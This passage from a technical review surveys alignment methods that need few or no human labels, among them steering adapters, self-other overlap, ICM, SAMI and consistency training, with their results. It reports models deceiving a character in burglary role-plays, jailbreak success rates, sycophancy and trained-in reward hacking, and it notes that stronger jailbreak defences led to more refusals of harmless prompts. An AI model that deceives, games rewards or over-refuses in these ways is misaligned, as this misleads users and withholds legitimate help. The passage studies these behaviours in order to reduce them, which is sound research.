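Training learns the rotation $R$ and $\Delta S$, which rescales the directions. $W_{\mathrm{res}}$, the part of the original matrix outside its strongest singular directions, stays fixed. The output directions in $U$ also stay fixed, so the adapter changes what a layer responds to but not the directions in which it writes its output. $R(-\alpha)$ is the inverse of $R(\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ give rotations by the same angle in opposite directions. Setting $\alpha = 0$ restores the original matrix.

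Training takes about an hour on one A100 graphics processor for models of up to 4 billion parameters, compared with seconds to compute a mean difference. Clark tried several simpler designs first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model by adding a small matrix to each large one, either failed to learn or lowered the loss without steering the model. DPO-style losses on the activations made the model's output collapse.

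### Transfer from honesty prompts to moral dilemmas

For the main test, Clark trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on 800 honesty pairs and evaluated it on DailyDilemmas, a separate benchmark of 1,360 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a private project and must decide whether to report it. The benchmark's annotators marked honesty and responsibility as reasons to report it, and avoiding conflict as a reason not to. Clark checked whether the model's preferred yes-or-no answer flipped as $\alpha$ changed. This is a demanding form of the transfer test described earlier, because the training prompts contain no conflicts between values.

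Clark devised a score called Steering F1 for the experiment. It rises with the share of honesty-related answers that flip in the intended direction, and falls when they flip in the wrong direction or when answers flip on control questions that honesty should not affect. AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for engineered prompts, 4.5 for simple instructions to be honest or dishonest, and 0.0 for activation addition. Its score was therefore 2.4 times that of engineered prompts and 6.9 times that of simple instructions.

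Activation addition scored 0.0 in Gemma-3-1B, where it flipped no answers, even on the control questions. The vector may have been too weak at the strength used, so the score doesn't show that its direction was wrong. In Qwen3-4B it scored 6.1, not far below AntiPaSTO's 9.3.

| Model | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompt | Activation addition | Control answers flipped by AntiPaSTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9% |
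| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 47.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B* | 43.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-14B* | 25.7 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B* | 9.4 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 50.6% |

For the three models with an asterisk, the AntiPaSTO figure is the best from an exploratory search over settings. Most random starting points failed on these models, so the scores show what the method can reach but are a poor guide to what a new user should expect. Even with this advantage, AntiPaSTO's score on Llama-3.1-8B was less than half that of a simple prompt. Clark has no explanation for this, and model size can't be the reason, since the method did well on the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

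Results also vary with the random seed. The standard deviation on Gemma-3-1B was 5.3 points over three seeds, and Clark describes 5 to 7 points as typical. In 500 runs on several models, the adapter often moved a model more easily in one direction than the other, but only 8% of questions showed the same asymmetry across seeds.

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, are harder to interpret than the main result because the complete method scored only 21.4 in that comparison. Weighting each direction by how reliably it separates the two settings added 7.2 points and cut the spread across seeds from 22.7 to 4.7. Clark turns on the ordering constraint only halfway through training, and turning it on from the start reduced the score from about 15 to below 1. The constraint is therefore an important part of the method, even if it has no effect once the model satisfies it. Clark also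 says that the SVD adapter may not be essential, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of every LoRA variant.

### Flips on the control questions

The control questions concern, for example, whether a sum is correct or whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour. The revised paper reports that AntiPaSTO flipped 47.0% of these answers in Gemma-3-1B, but Clark has elsewhere given the figure as 2.1%. Whether the method is precise depends on which figure is correct, and the formula for Steering F1 can be used to check.

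Let $n$ be the share of honesty questions that flipped correctly minus the share that flipped wrongly, and $a$ the share of control answers that flipped. If the two sets of questions count equally, precision is $n/(n+a)$ and recall is $n$. The F1 score, which is their harmonic mean, then simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{1 + n + a}$$

In Gemma-3-1B, 29.9% of honesty answers flipped as intended and 1.9% flipped the wrong way, so $n = 0.28$. With $a = 0.470$, the formula gives 32.0 out of 100, close to the reported 31.2. With $a = 0.021$, it gives 43.0.

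This calculation leaves out two parts of Clark's metric, which weights each flip by the model's initial confidence and multiplies the score by a factor that penalises weak shifts in probability. The paper gives weighted rates for the honesty questions (26.9% and 1.6%) but only the raw rate for the controls. Using the weighted rates lowers the two results to 29.4 and 39.7, and the penalty could lower both further, so the formula can't confirm the control rate exactly. But 47.0% fits better and is in line with the other models in the table, where AntiPaSTO flipped between 17% and 68% of control answers.

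The adapter changed 47.0% of the control answers, a larger share than of the honesty answers. A run on Olmo 3 Think, which Clark presents as a clean example, shows the same pattern. Between $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha = +1$, the average log-odds moved by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on mathematics and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences.

Some of this may be the trait itself spreading to other questions. The training prompts pair dishonesty with plain factual questions, and a model that learns to say "Berlin" when dishonest could reasonably also get sums wrong. That wouldn't explain the results on favourite colours, but a general tilt towards "yes" could. Such a tilt would also look like honesty on any dilemma where the proposed action is the honest one. In the method's favour, intended flips on the honesty questions outnumbered wrong ones by about 16 to 1, so the effect is far from random.

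Clark also presents a single dilemma, about telling a white lie to one's boss after arriving late, as an example of smooth control. The score in favour of the lie was 1.125 with the adapter set to honesty, 0.625 with it off and 1.000 with it set to dishonesty. The model recommended the lie in all three cases and favoured it most when steered towards honesty. The changes are not monotonic, although Clark describes them that way.

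### Human choices in a self-supervised method

Clark counts two human choices, the words "honest" and "dishonest". But the loss doesn't determine which setting of $\alpha$ makes the model honest, and this varies by seed, so Clark uses a small validation set to decide. Zou and colleagues needed labelled examples for the same reason. Human judgement also affected the results for the largest models, because the search for good settings kept the runs with the highest Steering F1, which depends on the value annotations in DailyDilemmas. These are still far fewer judgements than RLHF needs, and none of them rates an answer the model wrote.

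AntiPaSTO can change a model's behaviour in ways that instructions can't easily. Olmo 3 Think's average honesty score fell from 0.3 to −0.4 whether the model was told to be honest or dishonest, whereas the adapter moved the score both up and down. Prompts that ask a safety-trained model to behave badly often produce a refusal or a comment on the request. Clark therefore sees the method mainly as a debugging tool that an auditor could use to check whether a model still appears honest after its internal state is changed. Clark doesn't propose it as a replacement for other alignment methods, and the experiments couldn't support that claim because they don't include a model trained on honesty preferences with DPO. The DPO-style losses that failed were applied to activations, which is a different procedure.

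### Steerability after DPO in Olmo 3

Clark comes closest to studying preference optimisation when comparing checkpoints from Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, training splits into an Instruct branch, with chat and explicit safety data, and a Think branch, with long reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Each branch then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.

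| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

AntiPaSTO's Steering F1 fell after DPO in both branches, then rose above its starting point in the Think branch. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters near the output that block persona changes, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure flexible.

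The evidence for this is weak. All the scores are low, and the drops of 1.2 and 3.0 points are smaller than the typical variation between seeds on other models. The untuned base model scored 0.0, so steerability doesn't simply decline as post-training proceeds. In the Instruct branch, the score for simple prompts also fell from 10.8 after SFT to 0.0 after DPO, which suggests that the model became harder to influence by any method. Model size decided the labels in Olmo 3's DPO pairs, so any effect DPO had on steerability here didn't come from learning human preferences.

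### Making representations of self and other match

Self-other overlap fine-tuning trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly, whereas AntiPaSTO trains two representations to move apart on command. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from neuroscience, where some studies find that unusually altruistic people respond to others' distress with brain activity more like their response to their own. The researchers reasoned that a model must represent someone's situation differently from its own to deceive them, so reducing the difference might reduce deception.

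They wrote prompts in matched versions. In one, the model is planning to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob is planning to steal it, and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two activations at the output of one attention layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(A^{\mathrm{self}}_i - A^{\mathrm{other}}_i\big)^2$$

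Here $m$ is the number of entries in each activation. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing small LoRA matrices in the attention layers. LoRA worked here although it failed for Clark, perhaps because this method requires a change in only one direction.

The test prompt gives the model the role of someone who shares a house with Bob and knows which of two rooms holds a cheap object and which holds an expensive one. This person wants to steal the expensive object and keep others from stealing it. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers count an answer as deceptive if it names the room with the cheap one. They trained each of three models with five random seeds and tested each version on 250 variants of the prompt, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They also tried two other scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which models without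 this training deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time.

| Deceptive answers | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar test, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar test, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar test, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

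The reductions on the burglar test were large, and they carried over to the new stories in the two larger models but mostly not in Mistral 7B. Much of the improvement remained when the burglar's name or the wording of the question changed, but none remained in the treasure hunt. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, barely changed for Mistral and fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 10 for the other two.

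It is less clear that the models learned honesty. A model recommending a room to itself would name the one with the expensive object. Training the activations for Bob's version to match those for the model's own version could therefore teach the model to name that room whoever asks, and the test counts this answer as honest. A scenario in which Bob wants the cheap object would show whether the model had learned honesty or only to name the room with the expensive object. The prompt also casts the model as a thief with something to hide, so the high deception rates before training partly reflect the assigned role.

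Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models had confused themselves with Bob. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models always said correctly where Bob believed it to be, and the largest did so 95.2% of the time. This makes a general merging of self and other unlikely. It also means the models kept the knowledge of other minds that deception requires, so the training may have changed only how they use it in certain requests. The measured overlap doesn't closely track the change in behaviour. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points while the average difference across the MLP parts of the layers stayed at 0.527. The researchers then measured the attention parts, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.7.

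A second experiment used two agents in a simple simulated space, each with a network of two layers of 64 units. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and received a reward for luring the other to the wrong one. Further training with the overlap loss made its movements resemble those of an agent that had no reason to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for deception. Because complete overlap would destroy distinctions the agent needs, the loss included a second term, not used in the language-model experiments, that kept the agent's velocity close to its earlier values. Carauleanu and colleagues describe their text scenarios as simplified and propose future tests on models trained to hide their intentions over long periods. They expect the method to complement RLHF rather than replace it.

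### Steering with preference pairs that the model writes

Both of these methods use prompts, but not the model's own answers, during training. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) presents AlignEZ, a method for base models that uses answers but needs no gradient descent. For each query, the model first describes the traits of a helpful agent and of a harmful one, then answers the query under each description. The description used to produce each answer determines its label, so the two answers form a preference pair without a rater. The researchers discard pairs whose activations are too similar, since a base model often strays from its instructions.

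They then subtract the activation for each harmful answer from that for its helpful partner and apply SVD to the differences. The result is a set of directions instead of a single steering vector. For each new query, the method keeps only some of the directions, according to the sign of their cosine with the query's activation. To strengthen helpful content, it edits the activation $x$ at five layers by going through the directions $\theta$ in turn:

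$$x \leftarrow x + \tanh(\langle x, \theta \rangle)\, \theta$$

To remove harmful content, it subtracts the component along $\theta$ wherever that component is positive.

The first formula strengthens the activation's component along $\theta$, whether that component is positive or negative. If $\theta$ has length 1, a component of 0.5 becomes about 0.96, and a component of −0.5 becomes about −0.96. The sign of $\theta$ also does not indicate which end of the direction is helpful, because it is as arbitrary as the sign of a principal component, and the method's equations include no step for choosing it. The edits may still improve answers by amplifying directions relevant to quality, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to the model's preference for helpful answers over harmful ones.

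Adila and colleagues tested AlignEZ on four base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of task, using GPT-4 as the judge. They subtracted the share of answers judged worse than the unedited model's from the share judged better. The difference averaged 7.2 percentage points and was positive in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition, described in the previous section, it was positive in 12 and 9 combinations, although their vectors came from human preference data. AlignEZ's average gain is modest, given that the unedited models had no post-training. In mathematics and coding, for instance, the smallest model's edited answers won 41.0% of comparisons and lost 38.4%.

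Adila (2026), in *Representation-Centric Approaches to Foundation Model Adaptation*, reports that prompting with the same self-written descriptions made answers worse where AlignEZ improved them. This is evidence for editing activations rather than prompting in base models, which follow instructions poorly, but it may not hold for chat models. Adila also finds that reward models score the self-written helpful answers above the harmful ones, so the pairs carry information about quality, though it is somewhat noisy.

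AlignEZ can also be applied after preference training. Adila and colleagues report that a model trained by DPO on 1% of a preference dataset, then edited with AlignEZ, performed about as well as one trained by DPO on 25%. In that experiment, the self-generated pairs replaced most of the human comparisons.

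## Training on a model's own answers and consistency

AlignEZ used a model's own answers to edit its activations, while other methods use them to change its weights. Advocates of these other methods usually argue that a model pretrained on enough human text already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so developers only need to draw them out, which they call elicitation. If that is right, agreement among a model's own answers could replace human ratings.

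### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It turns a task into statements to label true or false, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". It then searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

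Here $D$ is the set of statements $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. $P_\theta$ is the probability a pretrained model gives to one label when its prompt contains all the other labelled statements. The sum is called mutual predictability, and it is high when the labels all seem to follow one concept. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$, which starts at 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I(D)$. The rules for contradictions are simple. For example, two different answers to one question can't both be true, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

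Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Their example has no numbers, so the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logarithms | Contradictions | Score |
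|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labelling scores higher than its mirror image because the pretrained model already associates honesty with harmlessness. Unlike Clark's method and some steering vectors, ICM therefore doesn't need labelled examples to work out which way round the labels go. But labelling everything true scores highest, even though the formula counts two contradictions against it (it counts each pair in both orders). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly, which rules out the labelling in the last row.

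Thousands of statements have too many possible labellings to try them all, so the researchers use a search method called simulated annealing. The search starts from eight randomly labelled statements. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labelled statements, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and declines. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search correct poor early labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

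They tested ICM on TruthfulQA, on checking solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and on choosing the better of two answers to a request from the Alpaca dataset. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the other two.

| Accuracy (%) | Base model, prompted | Trained on human or benchmark labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM labels |
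|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K checking | 48 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

ICM came within about one point of training on the correct labels in the first two tasks. In Alpaca, it beat crowdsourced labels from one annotator per pair. Accuracy there means agreement with a majority of four annotators, so at 68.0% the model's choice of the better answer still differs from the majority's on nearly a third of pairs.

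A control experiment supports the idea that ICM draws on something in the model. Wen and colleagues made label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. The models did clearly worse when given these labels as examples in the prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

### A reward model and an assistant from ICM labels

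To build a chat assistant, the researchers had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers by which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest. Production answers are too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on part of the labels and relabels the rest. They trained a reward model on the final labels, then used it to train an assistant with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

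The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant did by another reward model's standards. When Wen and colleagues tested the two Sonnet reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult parts of the test, it reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance.

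This version of ICM ends in preference-style training, as Constitutional AI does. It keeps the second and third steps of RLHF but replaces the contractors' comparisons with the model's own. Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with Constitutional AI, in which case people would write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. People also choose the questions, the rules for contradictions and the wording of the claim that the model judges. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical study of ICM and related methods, describes the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

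### Moral judgements without moral labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with human annotators at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models agreed with the annotators less often. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

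Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, so even the high scores come mostly from cases on which annotators agreed. These scores show that a base model can predict common moral opinion, but not that it reasons morally or would act on that opinion.

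The study's result on social bias is harder to interpret. The test combines human rights with 213 identities, as in "women have the right to equal pay", and counts a failure to affirm the right as an error. ICM made errors on 4.1% of statements, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. But some of the statements are doubtful as descriptions of the world, because the identities include people from countries that deny the rights in question. All the models did better when the statements were about the rights people *should* have. ICM also favours labels that predict one another, so on this test it could give the same answer for every group regardless of the model's biases.

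Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model on 4,000 ICM labels and used it to extend the labels to about 199,000 examples. The reward model reached 71% to 75% accuracy, close to that of one trained on human labels. A policy trained against the ICM reward model won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained against the human-supervised one. The ICM reward model's accuracy gives no reason to expect such a lead, so the win rate should be replicated before it is taken as evidence that ICM gives better moral training than human labels.

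### SAMI and written principles

An earlier method left the choice of values to a written text. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, introduced SAMI, which trains a model to make its answers depend more strongly on the principles in its prompt. One language model writes principles and their opposites, and the researchers combine these into short "constitutions". The model in training answers each query under several constitutions. For a query $x$ and $C$ constitutions, where $y_j$ is the answer written under constitution $c_j$, training raises

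$$\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)$$

The first logarithm compares the answer with those written under other constitutions, and the second compares how likely the answer is under its own constitution and under the others. Suppose there are two constitutions and an answer is three times as likely under its own as under the other. The second logarithm is then $\log(3/2) = 0.41$. It would be zero if the constitution made no difference, and it can't exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$.

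After Mistral 7B had been trained for three rounds, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the base model's on 66% of requests for help and 77% of requests that test harmlessness. Against Mistral's instruction-tuned version, the rates were about 55% and 57%. Each comparison used 250 queries, so the standard error is about 3 points, and the lead over the instruction-tuned version on helpfulness could be due to chance. On summarisation, the trained Mistral 7B lost slightly to the instruction-tuned version, while a larger model, Mixtral, won 65% of comparisons with that version.

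The final model in the dialogue experiment was trained for only six gradient steps on 768 examples. It probably did not learn a new skill in so few steps, which fits the view that SAMI strengthens an existing link between principles and behaviour. Fränken and colleagues say the method needs at least a weak link to start with, and that too much training produces gibberish.

The objective would train a model to follow a harmful constitution as readily as a helpful one, so a person still has to choose which to use. Human feedback can also influence training through the model that writes the principles, which in these experiments was Claude 3 Opus or the instruction-tuned Mistral.

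In a later test on Llama 3.1 8B, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) found that SAMI beat DPO in 57.5% of comparisons on following principles. The researchers first tried to generate the training answers with the base model, but switched to the instruction-tuned version. This weakens the result as evidence that the base model had what it needed to follow principles.

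### Answering a pressured prompt like a plain one

Consistency training starts from cases where a model already behaves well and extends that behaviour to harder prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds pressure. For example, the clean prompt might be a factual question, and the wrapped version might add that the user prefers a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals, the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the wrapped version adds text that has made it comply.

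They compare two ways of training the model to ignore the wrapper. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on outputs. The model writes an answer $y$ to the clean prompt, and training then lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{wrapped prompt})$. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream and uses no answers at all:

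$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\Big\| h_{t,\ell}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{\mathrm{init}}_{t,\ell}(\text{clean}) \Big\|^2$$

The average runs over all layers $\ell$ and over the tokens $t$ that both versions of the prompt share at the end. The target $h^{\mathrm{init}}$ comes from the model before training and stays fixed.

Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could work. In Gemma 2 2B, they copied the clean prompt's activations into the run on the wrapped prompt, and the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%. They also trained models with DPO, again without collecting anyone's preferences, by treating the answer to the clean prompt as preferred and the answer to the wrapped prompt as dispreferred.

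| Wrong suggestions resisted (%) | Before training | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The internal and output objectives worked about equally well against sycophancy, but the output objective worked much better against jailbreaks. The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, one of two test sets.

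| Successful jailbreaks (%) | Before training | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 2.2 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 20.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 5.6 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 3.5 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

The stronger defence led to more refusals of harmless requests. On 105 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% before training, 95.2% after ACT, 73.1% after BCT and 63.8% after DPO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ACT lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in two of the five models, while BCT's largest loss was 1.2 points. These results don't support Irpan and colleagues' claim that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU.

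BCT and ACT made models similarly resistant to sycophancy through different internal changes. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, and ACT barely lowered the loss that BCT minimises. Training on outputs therefore changed behaviour without making the two internal states match, as critics of output training would expect, but training the states to match brought no clear advantage in behaviour. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT to be either too hard to train or significantly better, and say they were wrong. The comparison isn't decisive, because they matched only the final tokens that both prompts share (matching every token made the models behave erratically), which leaves ACT weaker against wrappers that add text at the end.

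People still choose the clean prompts and the wrappers, and set up the filter that keeps only cases where the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is acceptable. They also decide which cues are irrelevant. A user's opinion should not change the answer to a sum, but it may be relevant when the user asks for advice.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) extends the approach and lists persona drift among its applications. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends it to four new threats and reports promising results, including some transfer between threats.

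### Is the desired behaviour already in the model?

ICM's results are good evidence that pretrained models contain usable concepts of truth and mathematical correctness, but they don't establish that an unsupervised method will find the concept a developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a case where ICM can't. They defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, asked the model only which of two poems was better, and found that ICM did no better than guessing.

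A more worrying problem arises when the model has learned the right concept but another one stands out more. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements from a fact-checking website were true. With almost every method they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they added a character's agreement to one of two mathematics solutions at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. The methods' predictions were also nearly as confident for political opinions as for mathematics, which is a bad sign for applying them to contested moral questions.

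Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting as their closest substitute for ICM, which they didn't test. In bootstrapped prompting, a model repeatedly relabels a dataset using its own earlier labels as examples. Earlier work had found that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. It was the only method that didn't default to labelling toxicity when the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, but it failed on the political statements.

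A concept that the model represents well may still not govern its behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained flaws into open models and then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. The table shows how ACT and BCT changed the rate of each flaw, with 20 runs per entry.

| Change in the flaw (percentage points) | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
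| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy increased after both BCT and ACT, but only the increase after ACT was statistically significant. This differs from Irpan and colleagues' result because their models usually answered the clean prompt well, whereas Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave bad answers even to the clean prompt, so training for consistency spread the flaw. Africa and Mani suggest that, in general, consistency training weakens inconsistent flaws and strengthens consistent ones.

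Some of the improvement may have little to do with consistency. Africa and Mani also fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without selecting or comparing answers. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The consistency methods that generate labels raised harmful compliance on a separate benchmark in 489 of 494 runs, although the average score stayed low.

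Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base Llama 3.1 models and lowered it by 0.2 in the Instruct versions. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to RLHF, though the comparison can't separate its effect from those of other post-training stages. They recommend reducing sycophancy through supervised training or RLHF before applying consistency training. On this evidence, consistency training is better suited to preserving good behaviour from earlier training than to instilling it in a base model.

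## The case for preference data, and steering vectors trained on it

Consistency training works best on a model that already behaves well, and preference optimisation is one of the main ways developers get such a model. The loss functions used in preference optimisation are also useful for training steering vectors, so the two methods are not entirely separate alternatives.

### Why developers keep preference data

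Raters can express a judgement by comparing two answers even when they couldn't put it into words. Suppose a bank customer asks why a payment failed, and two answers contain the same facts. One opens with the likely cause, the other with three sentences of sympathy. Most people could quickly pick the better answer, but few could write a rule that would also pick the better one in the next case. A researcher has to name the quality before building a contrast pair, whereas DPO needs only the rater's choice.

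Some evidence suggests that such qualities don't reduce to a single direction. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained a method on preference pairs and compared the shifts it produced with the vectors that contrastive activation addition gives for the same 150 concepts. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as answering in another language or format, and less well for the way an answer frames or develops an argument. A fixed direction might still work for these latter concepts, since the poor match shows only that the trained method used a different one.

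A model trained on comparisons can also learn to respond differently in different contexts. The preferred reply to a request for a phone number may be one line long, while the preferred reply to a question about a diagnosis may be detailed. DPO evaluates each pair at its own prompt, so the model can learn both preferences. A brevity vector at a fixed strength pushes both replies towards brevity. Activation capping reduces this disadvantage by adjusting the size of the push to the input, but it still pushes along one direction.

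When training ends, the developer has an ordinary set of weights, so the operator doesn't have to intercept activations at a chosen layer or pick a steering strength. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that even a LoRA adapter adds no computation at run time once a developer merges its small matrices into the original weights. This is an advantage over steering that depends on the input, but it matters less against a constant steering vector, which a developer can write into the model's bias terms.

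Advocates can also argue that every alternative so far has needed human judgement somewhere, from Clark's labelled examples to SAMI's constitutions. If people have to judge anyway, comparisons let them make thousands of choices between concrete answers, so one careless choice does little harm, whereas a badly chosen word pair can spoil a whole steering vector. But this argument supports human involvement better than it supports comparisons, since outsiders can inspect a page of written principles far more easily than 100,000 choices.

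### Preference training in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released the data for Olmo 3 along with the checkpoints that Clark compared, so outsiders can see what the developers wanted from each stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in both the Think and Instruct branches. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, post-training took about 9 days on a large cluster, compared with about 47 days for the earlier stages.

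Ettinger and colleagues use DPO mainly to improve reasoning in the Think models. They report gains at every stage, and say that the preference pairs extend the model's reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone can provide and prepare it for reinforcement learning. In the Instruct models, they use DPO to improve conversation, adding pairs that span several turns and adjusting the lengths of the answers to encourage concise replies. Later reinforcement learning improved performance further while the replies stayed short.

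Brevity is a good example of what a comparison adds to a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of a short answer, but it doesn't identify a longer answer as worse. A preference pair trains the model to favour the short answer over a padded answer to the same request.

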